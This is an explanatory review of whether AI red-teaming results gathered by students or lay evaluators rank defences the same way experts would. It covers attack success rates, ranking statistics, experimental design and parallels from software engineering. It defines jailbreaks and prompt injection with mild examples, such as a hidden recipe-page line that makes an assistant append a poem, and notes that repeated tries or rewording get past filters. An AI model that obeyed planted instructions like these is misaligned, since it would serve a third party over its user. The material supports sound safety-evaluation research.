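# Expert, Student and Lay Evaluators of AI Systems: Do Their Rankings Agree?

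## Who evaluates AI systems, and why might it matter?

Much of the testing of AI systems depends on people. Some type requests into a chatbot to see whether it will misbehave, and some judge whether the answers are acceptable. They may be experts, with years of practice in breaking software or long training in the subject at issue, or they may be students, paid online workers, or members of the public who entered a contest. Experts are scarce and expensive, so companies and researchers often use the other groups, then report that one model is safer than another, or that one defence stops more attacks, as if the result held in general. But experts might have reached a different result. This concern arises mostly with large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt). It also arises with attacks on these models and with the defences, such as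 filters or extra training, that developers add to stop them.

### Basic terms

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. For example, a bakery might ask its staff to try to get free cakes from its ordering chatbot before any customer does. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the formal term to the US military of the 1960s, which used a "red team" to model Soviet behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer security later adopted the idea. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, argue that AI developers inherited both the term and the assumption that the threat is a hostile outsider trying to break the system, which overlooks everyday users whom the system treats badly.

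Members of the public and technology companies' internal teams both now test AI models under the name "red-teaming". *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes how the two kinds of testing developed in parallel. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. The guidance lists red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", alongside surveys and focus groups, but also advises that red teams should have expertise in the relevant domain.

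A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a pupil might word a question so that a homework assistant built to give only hints gives the full answer. In a prompt injection, instructions in material the model reads divert it from its user's task. For example, a recipe page might contain a hidden line telling any AI assistant to end its summary with a poem about cheese, and the assistant adds the poem.

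The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which a judge decided that the attack had succeeded. If the bakery's staff try twenty wordings and get a free cake with five of them, the ASR per attempt is 25%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count the attacker's goals rather than single attacks, and that some studies treat a goal as reached if any one of many tries works. They calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A beginner who makes many tries can therefore record a higher rate than a skilled attacker who gets one, and readers could infer little about the difference in skill from the two rates.

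### The groups who do the testing

An evaluator population is the group from which a study draws its evaluators. Six of them recur in work on AI:

- professional red-teamers, who attack systems for a living, inside a developer or for an outside firm;
- domain specialists, such as physicians or biologists, who know the subject in which a failure would do harm;
- students, usually of computing or of the subject concerned, who have some training and little practice;
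- crowdworkers, whom a study hires through an online platform and pays by the task or the hour;
- self-selected competitors, who enter an open contest for prize money, reputation or interest, and whose skill may range from none to very high;
- ordinary users, who bring no special knowledge beyond their own experience of such systems.

The boundaries between experts, students and lay people are loose. A student may win a competition, and a crowdworker may be a retired nurse, so it helps to ask what each person is expert *in*. Security expertise consists largely of thinking like an adversary, which means working out who would attack, with what resources, and by what route. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams could learn from security teams how to imitate realistic adversaries and work under formal rules of engagement. Security teams, in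 turn, have to learn that AI systems fail in new ways and often contain faults that nobody can patch.

Skill in prompting models is a practical sense of how a model reacts to wording, context and persistence, and people can acquire it without a background in security. It is also separate from knowledge of a subject such as biology. A biologist may recognise a dangerous answer immediately but give up at the model's first refusal, while a practised jailbreaker may get the answer in minutes without knowing whether it is correct. Drawing on earlier research, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) note in *Organization Matters* that effective manual red-teaming needs both subject knowledge and an understanding of how to probe a model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that technical teams look for model vulnerabilities, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for problems of values,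 and domain specialists for effects in the real world.

Professional evaluators do not always have long experience. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and the most experienced had four years. The sample is small, comes from one country, and was recruited partly through participants' own contacts, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, because the field is so young, the gap in experience between an "expert" group and a good student group could be narrower than readers would expect from the labels.

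Studies also differ in the expertise they require of evaluators. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 by automated systems. Stated requirements ranged from none, through crowdworkers and lay participants, to licensed professionals and security practitioners. The review's appendix groups the human exercises by participant expertise, listing four with expert red-teamers, nine with domain experts, two with crowdworkers and one with the general public. One exercise appears in two of these categories, so more than half of the 38 have no listed level of expertise, and there is no category for students. The instructions for automated attackers often tell a model to act as an "expert" but rarely define the term.

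Readers who want to compare two published results by the evaluators' skill often lack the information to do so. Even when they have it, skill is rarely the only difference between the studies. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowd teams worked under time limits and could reach the models only through an API (a programming interface that passes requests to the model and returns its answers). The subject experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and some could use versions of the model without its safety guardrails. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks across the exercises in the 2026 review, and Feffer and colleagues found in simulations that the wording of the instructions alone can change success rates. If experts in one study find more than crowdworkers in another, the cause may be their knowledge or the extra time they had.

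### Attacking and judging

People take two roles in these exercises. Attackers try to cause a failure, and judges decide whether an output counts as a failure or which of two outputs is better. The appendix to the 2026 review lists 17 human exercises under prompting and four under evaluation, and in some exercises the same people did both. Automated systems can also take either role.

Mistakes by unskilled judges are easier to audit than mistakes by unskilled attackers. When a judge mislabels an output, an expert can reread it later and correct the label, provided that someone kept the output. But a failure that an attacker didn't find leaves no record, so readers of the results can't distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack.

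How much expertise a judge needs depends on the kind of failure. Anyone can see that a bakery's chatbot gave away a cake, but few people can tell whether a laboratory procedure would work or whether a medical answer leaves out an essential warning. Judging whether a response breaks a policy also requires knowing the policy. One study reported success rates above 80% for test prompts it classed as requests for political activity forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy, and concluded that the models were failing to uphold the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues later reread ten test prompts from this category. They found that compliance would clearly break the policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and clearly did not break it in two.

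Poor judging can also make two equal systems look unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge labels 80% of the outputs correctly for both. But the judge misses more successful attacks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates average 46% and 60%. Any difference in the systems' ranking would come entirely from the judge's errors. Lay judges could therefore agree with experts on most individual outputs and still rank the systems differently.

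### Level, order and worst case

Suppose the bakery wants to know what professionals would find if they tested four candidate defences for its chatbot, but it can afford to test them only with students. The students' results might predict how often professionals' attacks would get through each defence, how the defences would rank from strongest to weakest, or the worst failure professionals could find, such as a discount code that empties the shop. The results might predict one of these well but not the others.

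Students and professionals may rank defences in the same order even if their scores differ. Professionals know more approaches and give up less easily, so they may get through every defence more often than students do. If their advantage is about the same against each defence, all four scores rise and the ranking stays the same. A buyer could then use the students' results to choose a defence, though those results would be a poor guide to how safe the chatbot is. Ranking transfer is the extent to which the order found with one evaluator population holds with another.

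Students and professionals can rank defences differently when skill helps more against some defences than others. Suppose one defence blocks a long list of familiar phrases, and another checks, somewhat unreliably, what the customer is asking for. Students who use the familiar phrases are blocked by the first nearly every time but occasionally get past the second. Professionals notice the list, reword their requests and get past the first easily, but have more trouble with the second. The students' results would therefore rank the first defence as stronger, while the professionals' results would rank the second as stronger. The two groups might still have similar average success rates across all four defences, despite ranking them differently. If the students never get past any defence, all four score zero and there is no student ranking to apply to professionals.

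A single attempt can reveal a system's worst failure, so two groups whose attempts are equally good on average can still find very different worst failures. Five professionals may find one serious failure that a thousand students never come near, and it will hardly change an average score. The number of evaluators matters as well as their skill, because a large crowd makes more attempts and may try an odd request that no professional would think of. Someone has to recognise the failure as serious when it appears, so the result also depends on who judges the outputs.

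The most useful kind of evaluation result depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two defences at the same price mainly needs to know which ranks higher, while deciding whether a system is safe enough to release requires knowing how safe it is. If one failure of that system could do grave harm, its worst case matters more than its ranking or overall level of safety.

### The case for non-experts and its risks

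Cost is the most obvious reason to use non-experts, followed by speed, since a platform can supply several hundred crowdworkers sooner than a laboratory can recruit ten available specialists. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, describe a tension between the volume of testing that AI systems now need and the wish to keep human expertise central. NIST advises that red-teaming by the general public can be more effective with large groups. Where specialists are hard to find, it suggests having experts revise or check prompts written by members of the public. Prompt templates may also close some of the gap between non-experts and experts, since earlier research cited by Ren and colleagues found that they improved the performance of non-expert red-teamers.

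Non-experts may also be the right evaluators. Most chatbot users are not security professionals or biologists, so a test with ordinary people may better reflect what will happen after release. It is also not obvious who counts as an expert on harms such as misgendering, cultural erasure or coded hate speech. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that users, particularly those from marginalised groups, may worry about these harms, which formal red-teaming rarely includes.

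Treating one group's results as if they came from another can be misleading. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd teams, short of time, mostly tested areas where it was easy to produce a successful attack, so harder areas might go untested. Subject experts set different priorities and explored their chosen risks in more detail. Feffer and colleagues attribute this partly to resources and partly to how the organisers selected the teams, so it isn't clean evidence about skill. Whatever the cause, a weak defence that no evaluator seriously challenged gets a low attack success rate and looks strong to anyone relying on the results.

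A wrong ranking can do harm even when everyone treats the scores with caution. A developer may have students attack two defences, discount both scores because professionals would break each defence more often, and install the one that students broke less often. If professionals would break that defence more often than the other, the developer has picked the wrong one, and adding a safety margin to both scores would not have changed the choice.

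## How can one test whether a ranking carries over from one group to another?

Suppose students get past one of the bakery's defences in 12% of their attempts and past another in 40%. The owner wants to know which defence will do better against other people, some of them far more skilled. An answer inferred from the students' results could be wrong, however many students take part.

### What an attack success rate estimates

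Medical researchers make the same kind of inference when they use the survival rate in a trial to estimate the survival rate in a wider population. The rate in the wider population is their estimand, the quantity they want to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues treat attack success rates in the same way. Their estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which is a description of the attacker's identity, goals, knowledge, access and resources. Their formal version consists of the criteria for success, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

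They argue that two conditions together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence: the two estimands must be worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity: the observed rates must accurately measure their estimands. Confidence intervals account for chance variation in a sample, but they can't fix a failure of either condition.

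Some published comparisons are incoherent. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first figure is based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second is based on a single response. They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that made the answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% on the same model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as using a jailbreak method.

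The same argument applies to evaluators. Students try the approaches they know, and experts draw on a larger and partly different set. Even if both groups have the same goals and one hour to work, each group's ASR estimates how often that group's own attacks succeed. Both may be valid, but they measure different things. Recruiting a thousand more students would give a more precise estimate of how often student attacks succeed, but no further information about expert attacks.

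Comparing defences within one group is more reliable than comparing success rates across groups. If the same students attack two defences under the same conditions, and the judging is equally accurate for both, the difference in attack success rates shows which defence does better against those students. The same holds for experts. The ranking carries over if the defence that does better against students also does better against experts. This can be true even if experts succeed five times as often as students.

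### When skill changes the order

A simple model shows when the order has to carry over and when it may not. Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds, and let

logit(p) = a(s − b)

where s is the attacker's skill, b is the difficulty of the defence, and a is a slope that sets how sharply success depends on skill. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% has a logit of zero. An attacker whose skill equals the difficulty of the defence succeeds half the time. Educational testers use the same formula, with pupils in place of attackers and exam questions in place of defences.

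If every defence has the same slope a, the difference in logits between defences A and B is a(s − b_A) − a(s − b_B), which simplifies to a(b_B − b_A) and so doesn't depend on the attacker's skill s. Whichever defence is harder for a beginner is therefore harder for everybody, and by the same amount on the logit scale. A group's mix of strong and weak attackers doesn't change the ranking either, because every member faces the same order.

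Many rating systems rest on this assumption. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reviews a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests, closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. In that model, the logit of one side's chance of winning is its strength minus its opponent's strength, which is the formula above with every slope equal to one. One route to the model starts from the intuition that if one sports team is more likely to beat K than to beat L, any other team should be too. If the teams are attackers and K and L are defences, this is ranking transfer. Anyone who builds a leaderboard of attackers and defences with such a model has assumed that the ranking transfers, so the ratings can't be evidence that it does.

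The order can change when the slopes are unequal. In this invented example, defence A has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1, and defence B has a slope of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0.5.

| Attacker skill (s) | ASR against A | ASR against B | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 40% | A |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | A |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% | equal |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | B |

Defence A behaves like the bakery's list of banned phrases, and defence B behaves like its unreliable check of what the customer is asking for. Students at skill 0 would recommend A, while professionals at skill 2 would recommend B. The curves cross at a skill of 1.33, so the ranking carries over from one group to another if everyone in both groups is on the same side of that point.

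The composition of the expert group also affects whether the rankings agree. Suppose a team of ten experts has seven members at skill 2 and three at skill 0. Its average success rate would be about 65% against A and 66% against B, so the team would narrowly agree with the students. If another strong attacker replaced one of the three beginners, the averages would become 73% and 70%, reversing the order. Some professional red-teamers have little experience, so a study could find agreement between students and experts mainly because its experts were not very skilled.

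Percentages can also make skill appear to matter differently across defences when it doesn't. For example, if two defences have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 1 and 0.5, attackers at skill 0 succeed against them 27% and 38% of the time, a gap of 11 points. Attackers at skill 4 succeed 95% and 97% of the time, a gap of 2 points. On the logit scale, the gap is 0.5 in both cases. Changing the scale can change whether two gaps are equal but not which defence ranks higher, which is one reason to test the order directly.

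### Generalising the direction of a difference

External validity is the social science term for whether a finding holds beyond the people, treatments, outcomes and settings of the original study. Generalising the size of an effect takes stronger assumptions than generalising its sign, or direction. A policymaker weighing costs against benefits needs the size, while somebody choosing between two options of equal cost may need only the sign. In the bakery example, the effect is the difference in success rates between two defences, and its sign shows the owner which to buy.

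Medical statisticians call a change of sign between groups a qualitative interaction, as when a treatment helps one group of patients and harms another. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, note that researchers often ask whether an average effect has the same sign across subgroups, because the answer helps them decide on treatment. Kim (2026), in *Testing Sign Agreement*, develops tests for any number of groups, including cases where the estimates are correlated. Kim applied two of the tests to the effect of unilateral divorce laws on divorce rates over eight periods after the reforms, and both rejected the hypothesis that the effect kept the same sign throughout.

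One of the statistics in Kim's paper is computed by dividing each group's estimated difference between systems A and B by its standard error, finding the largest positive and largest negative values, and taking whichever is smaller in size. The result is large only when there is strong evidence of differences in both directions. If students find A better than B by four standard errors and experts find B better than A by half a standard error, the statistic is 0.5. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the experts' result may be due to chance. With two independent groups, a test at the 5% level finds a reversal only if the differences are in opposite directions and each exceeds about 1.64 standard errors.

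The null hypothesis in Kim's tests is that the signs agree, so a small study will usually find no reversal even when there is one. A buyer who plans to rely on students needs the opposite test, where the null hypothesis is that at least one group doesn't favour A. The buyer can reject it only if both groups clearly favour A. If each group's result is significant at the 5% level, the conclusion that both favour A holds at that level without a correction for running two tests.

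Extending the conclusion to a third group that nobody can recruit, such as criminals, requires assuming that the effect in that group lies within the range of effects in the groups tested. In the invented example, testers at skills 0 and 1 would both prefer A, by 28 and 10 percentage points, so the results from those two groups would be consistent. But B is better against attackers at skill 2, so the effect for them lies outside that range. The shrinking gap between A and B would have been a warning, but recruiting some testers at least as skilled as the attackers who matter would help more.

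Comparing a published student study with a published expert study can rarely replace a new experiment. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, show that comparing the size or sign of findings across studies can mislead people about external validity unless the studies have essentially the same research design. Published red-teaming exercises differ in time limits, access, instructions and counting rules, so few pairs would meet this condition. If two of them disagree about which model is safer, the evaluators' skill is only one of several possible explanations.

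### Kendall's tau

With more than two defences, a rank correlation is a useful way to summarise how far the two groups' orders agree. It runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. One such measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of defences that the groups put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

In another invented example, students beat defences X, Y and Z 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and experts beat them 60%, 40% and 70% of the time. Both groups rank X and Y above Z, but students rank X above Y and experts rank Y above X. The groups agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A buyer who followed the students' ranking would install X, which experts beat 60% of the time, instead of Y, which they beat 40% of the time.

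Tau does not depend on where in the order the disagreement falls. With four defences, swapping either the best two or the worst two gives a tau of 0.67, but only swapping the best two affects someone buying one defence. A more useful number for that buyer is how much the wrong choice raises expert ASR, which is 20 percentage points in the example of X and Y.

Tau is hard to interpret when only a few methods are ranked. With three defences, it can take only four values, and two random orders have a one in six chance of being identical. Even a tau of 1 is therefore weak evidence that students' rankings predict experts' rankings. The chance of a perfect match falls to one in 24 with four defences and one in 120 with five.

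Agreement also depends on which defences are compared. If researchers add an unprotected chatbot that both groups break every time to X, Y and Z, both groups rank it last. That adds three pairs on which they agree, and tau rises from 0.33 to 0.67, yet the groups still disagree about which defence to buy. Researchers can therefore get high agreement by including a few obviously bad options, and may get low agreement if they compare only the best defences, because those defences differ little.

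Tau can rise when the students get worse, because scores of 0% create ties. Suppose the students are weaker, and get past X and Y 0% of the time and past Z 30% of the time. They now have no order for X and Y, the one pair on which they used to disagree with the experts. If ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement and the divisor stays at three, tau rises from 0.33 to 0.67. A common variant that adjusts for ties gives 0.82, and leaving out the tied pair gives 1. If the students fail against every defence, the adjusted version is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero. Ties at 100% cause the same problems, so anyone reporting tau should state how many ties there were and how the calculation treated them.

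### The noise ceiling

Two groups can also seem to disagree because their rankings are imprecise. Suppose the students' true success rates are 10% against X and 20% against Y. If they make 20 independent attempts on each, they will tie the two defences or put them in the wrong order about one time in four. With 50 attempts on each, this falls to about one time in ten. One person tends to repeat the same ideas, so real attempts are rarely independent and the error rates would usually be higher.

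Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between the defences. One way to estimate it is to split the students at random into two halves, correlate the halves' scores, and adjust for the smaller size of each half. If the reliability is 0.6 for the students and 0.8 for the experts, their measured scores would on average correlate at no more than the square root of 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.69, even if their true scores matched perfectly. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

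A measured correlation of 0.6 would look moderate, but it is 87% of the ceiling. With reliabilities of 0.95, the same correlation would point to real disagreement. The square-root formula applies to the ordinary correlation between scores, and tau has no equally simple version. For a comparable benchmark, researchers can split the experts into two groups and calculate tau between them. If the two groups agree at 0.5, a tau of 0.45 between students and experts is little reason to fault the students. A low ceiling shouldn't reassure anybody, though, because it means the study had little power to detect disagreement. The remedy is to collect more attempts from more people.

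### A design that would settle the question

The cleanest test is a crossed experiment, in which members of both groups attack every defence. Each person attacks the defences in a random order, because people learn as they go and would otherwise be better prepared for whichever defence came last. Both groups have the same goals, time, tools, pay and instructions. Judges apply the same criteria without knowing which group produced an output. The organisers also record every attempt, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that incoherent comparisons often cannot be corrected afterwards without very detailed data.

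Before recruiting anyone, the organisers have to decide what population each group represents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining the target population, including whether its members are novices or experts and whether they are used to AI. It also lists short, artificial tasks and rapidly changing systems among the threats to external validity. A crossed experiment therefore needs to freeze the version of the model and of each defence, and give people enough time to work as real attackers would.

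The main result is the group-by-method interaction, which measures how much the gap between two defences differs from one group to the other. In the invented example of A and B, the logit for A minus the logit for B is −1.6 for students and 0.8 for experts, so the interaction is 2.4. The analysis also has to report each group's own difference, because an interaction alone doesn't show a reversal. If the experts' difference were −0.6, the interaction would be 1, but both groups would still prefer A.

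The organisers should also fix a margin for acceptable disagreement before seeing any data. For example, they might decide that students are good enough if the defence they choose has an expert ASR no more than five percentage points above that of the best defence. The students pass only if the whole confidence interval for this difference falls within the margin. Without such a rule, a study too small to detect a difference could be mistaken for proof that there is none.

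Interactions take a lot of data to estimate. Suppose each group makes 200 independent attempts on each of two defences, with success rates near 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups' gaps in success rate across the two defences would extend about 14 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to five points either way would take roughly 1,540 attempts per group on each defence, and more if each person's attempts resemble one another. Experts are scarce and expensive, which may explain why researchers often rely on indirect evidence instead.

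Holding conditions equal also has a drawback. Professionals may normally use their own software, work for weeks and charge far more than students. Without those differences, the experiment measures what experts can do under a student's conditions, which may not be what the bakery needs to know. A third arm, in which experts work as they usually do, would show what they can do in practice. Comparing it with the other two would show how much of any change in the ranking came from the experts' working conditions.

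Even then, the experiment couldn't prove that expertise caused a difference, because researchers can't randomly assign people ten years of practice. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, makes the general point that an unseen factor may explain a difference between groups. Experts may, for example, be older, more confident or more interested in the task. The cause matters a great deal to someone hoping to fix the problem by training students, but hardly at all to a buyer who only wants to predict expert results from student results. The guide favours assigning the factor of interest at random where possible, which here could mean giving a random half of the students a course in red-teaming. That would test only the effect of the course, which is a small part of what separates a student from a professional.

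### Why the instructions have to match

Instructions are one of the conditions to hold equal, though they may look the least important. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions in the simulations from their 2026 study. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red-teamers, run by organisations such as Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each one for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. The same model then wrote and refined 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers aimed these at five target models. Of the 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 produced valid data. The attacking model, refinement method and automated judge stayed the same throughout.

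Success rates varied with the instructions. They were 21.7% when the instructions included examples of the harmful behaviour and 14.4% when they didn't, but 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9%) than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). In the statistical analysis, a typical change in the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, not far below the 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If students and experts had worked from different instructions, the wording alone could have produced a gap that looked like a difference in skill.

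The evidence is stronger for the effects of harm type and level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied, than for the effects of examples and definitions. Those came with the five original templates, so other features of the templates might explain the differences. The same patterns did appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more capable model as the attacker, and again with it as the target.

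A ranking may not transfer between groups if their instructions change the order of the targets as well as the success rates. The main statistical analysis can't show whether this happens, because it assumed that each feature of the instructions shifts the logit equally for every target. Some of the separate results suggest that this assumption is too simple. For harms to people's autonomy, moving from the broadest to the most specific instructions cut the success rate from 26.6% to 21.4% against Mistral-Small, and from 23.8% to 9.7% against Mistral-7B-v0.1, an older and smaller model. The order stayed the same, but the gap grew from about 3 points to 12, and it grew on the logit scale too. With about 500 attacks behind each figure, a gap of 3 points could be chance, so an evaluator with the broad instructions might have called the two models equal, while one with the specific instructions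 would have found a clear difference.

Every attacker in this experiment was a language model, so the results can't show how much instructions matter to people. Language models are very sensitive to wording, while a person may skim the instructions, forget them or ask the organiser what they mean. Feffer and colleagues state that such simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. The experiment also can't show whether students and experts would respond to the same wording in the same way. Feffer and colleagues cite work by Silk et al. (2021) indicating that expertise affects how people interpret and question the framing of a problem. Students might therefore keep to the examples they receive while experts ignore them, so identical instructions would hold back one group more than the other. A crossed experiment could check for this by giving a random half of each group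 a different version of the instructions.

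## What have other fields learned from using students in place of professionals?

Researchers in other fields have compared students with professionals for decades, most often in software engineering. They usually test new programming techniques on students, because working programmers cost more and have less time. Students took part in 87% of the experiments in a survey covering 1993 to 2002, according to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015). Professionals have remained rare since, making up 139 of the 1,752 participants (8%) in experiments that three journals published between 2015 and 2017, according to *The Price of Using Students* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2018). A company that adopts a technique on this evidence can't be sure it will help professionals, just as the bakery can't be sure that a defence students failed to break would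 stop an expert.

### Comparisons that carried over

Feitelson points out that most software experiments ask which of two approaches is better, so students only need to give the right relative result. In other words, the ranking has to transfer from students to professionals. It did in many of the studies he reviewed, although professionals were typically faster or more effective. He found the papers by searching for keywords and following references, not by a systematic protocol, so the balance of results may partly reflect which papers he came across.

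McMeekin and colleagues had 36 students and 26 professional developers look for defects in code using three inspection techniques. The professionals found about twice as many defects. McMeekin and colleagues reported no significant difference between the techniques, but Feitelson compared the spread of scores and saw nearly the same pattern in both groups, including which technique gave the most varied results. He concluded that the students' experiment was an excellent approximation of the professionals'. That seems generous, because when three techniques work about equally well, there is hardly any ranking for students to reproduce.

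Other comparisons in Feitelson's review had clearer results:

| Options compared | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive and offline debugging (1968) | 9 trainees, 12 experienced programmers | Interactive debugging helped both groups |
| Strategies for inspecting requirements (1998) | 48 graduate students, 18 professionals | Different scores, same conclusions about the strategies |
| Design diagrams with and without defects (2006) | 111 students, 48 professionals | Defects had a similar effect on both groups |
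| Code reading and two kinds of testing (1987) | 42 students, 32 professionals | Reading worked best for professionals; students had no clear best method |
| Centralised and delegated program designs (2004) | 158 students and consultants | The delegated design suited only the more skilled |

Any group would rank faulty diagrams last because they are obviously bad, like the unprotected chatbot in the earlier example. The result for code reading is harder to explain. The professionals' experience was mostly with testing, so they did not favour reading merely because they were used to it.

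Feitelson's conditions for using students depend on the task. First-year students are suitable for studies of beginners. Students near the end of a degree can compare simple tools that are quick to learn. More precise measurements need graduate students or students with industrial experience, preferably after testing each person's ability. He advises against using students for tasks that need expertise that takes years to acquire, or for studies of professional practice itself.

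Red-teaming includes tasks on both sides of that line. Anyone can learn in a few minutes to send a chatbot a list of reworded requests, so students could reasonably compare two defences against that approach. But finding a new way round a defence may take a specialist weeks, so by Feitelson's conditions a classroom experiment would be a poor substitute for one with specialists.

### When skill reverses the result

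Sjøberg and Bergersen's main objection is that a technique can help people at one skill level and hinder people at another, which they call a reversal effect. Pair programming, in which two people write code together, benefited junior developers but not senior ones. Krein and colleagues tested design patterns, which are standard solutions to common software design problems. The patterns mostly hindered students and mostly helped the most experienced and knowledgeable professionals, so a company relying on the student results would have rejected something that helps its most experienced staff.

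Results can reverse within the student and professional groups as well as between them. Arisholm and Sjøberg asked people to modify a program for a simple coffee machine. In one version a central component controlled everything, and in the other it delegated the details to other components, which specialists consider the better design. Undergraduates and junior consultants had trouble with the delegated version, while graduate students and senior consultants did better with it. In terms of the logit model, the curves crossed within both groups. A study comparing senior consultants with students would therefore have found agreement if the students were graduate students and a reversal if they were undergraduates.

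It is also hard to predict which group will gain more from a technique. In one experiment Feitelson describes, extra notes on design diagrams helped inexperienced students most, because experienced people could manage without them. In another, a different type of diagram helped able participants but made no significant difference to the rest.

When students and professionals get similar results, the reason may be which people happened to take part. Höst and colleagues asked 25 final-year students and 17 professionals, who averaged 11 years of experience, to judge how much each of ten factors delays a software project. The two groups gave similar judgements. Sjøberg and Bergersen find this unsurprising. The abilities of students and professionals overlap, and researchers usually recruit whoever is available, so a small study can easily include some strong students and some weak professionals.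 They also note that the task asked for opinions, which depend less on skill than writing code does.

They recommend measuring skill directly with a short test before the experiment. In their own studies, experience correlated with performance at only about 0.30, so it accounted for roughly 9% of the variation between people. AI researchers could likewise give every attacker the same practice target first, then check whether the gap between two defences widens, narrows or reverses as the practice score rises. They would learn more about attackers they did not recruit from this than from the labels "student" and "expert".

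### Which professionals?

Falessi and colleagues gathered the views of 65 specialists in software experiments, turned these into 14 statements, and asked 27 specialists how far they agreed, according to Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025), in *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*. Falessi and colleagues concluded that using students is a justifiable simplification in the laboratory. *Towards a Methodology for Participant Selection in Software Engineering Experiments* (Lenarduzzi, Dieste and colleagues, 2021) lists their other claims, including that students follow the assigned method more closely and are reliable stand-ins for developers in start-ups and small companies.

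A survey of opinion can't settle whether students' results match those of professionals. Sjøberg and Bergersen point out that the respondents generally disagreed with Falessi and colleagues about the drawbacks of using professionals. Falessi and colleagues also had an interest in the answer, having written that reviewers had rejected their papers too often for using students.

Shepperd (2018), in *Inferencing into the void*, objected that the debate lacked a defined population. Researchers in the field rarely say what population their samples are meant to represent, so nobody can judge whether the samples are representative. They also seldom sample at random. Lenarduzzi and colleagues cite a review of 236 papers in which only 3% of the studies used random sampling. Shepperd adds that the population includes tasks and settings as well as people, because researchers want their results to apply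 across different software and workplaces.

The same objection applies to AI defences, since students might predict how they would rank against a developer's own staff working for a week, but not against criminals working for a year.

Shepperd also questions whether students' obedience is an advantage. He argues that if professionals are less willing than students to use a technique as instructed, students are less useful for predicting how it would work in practice. This matters even more for attacks, because real attackers have no instructions to follow.

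### The effect of the setting

Testing real professionals doesn't guarantee realistic results. Shepperd cites an economics experiment in which Levitt, List and Reiley had professionals such as poker players play two-player games in a laboratory. They wanted to see whether the players would use minimax strategies, which limit the worst an opponent can do to them. The professionals behaved differently in the laboratory than at work, so the economists concluded that context and task matter as well as the person.

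Students can behave more like professionals when their setting changes. Feitelson describes a study by Berander of how people prioritize the features of a new product. Clients in industry tend to call nearly everything "most important". Students playing the client in a classroom divided the features evenly among the priority levels, but students working on a large project with industrial partners behaved like real clients.

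Slough and Tyson's warning about comparing studies with different designs applies to Bannerman and Martin's review of test-first development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. Three of six controlled experiments with students found that it sped up the work, and most found no effect on quality. Of eleven studies with professionals, four found that it slowed the work and eight found that it improved quality. The professional studies were mostly case studies of real projects, and Feitelson suggests that the type of study may explain why the results differ.

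Romano and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they found that students fixed bugs better than professionals. They combined data from two studies in Italy that used the same program, a version of Pac-Man with planted bugs. The 62 students fixed 55% of their bugs on average, and the 42 professionals fixed 28%.

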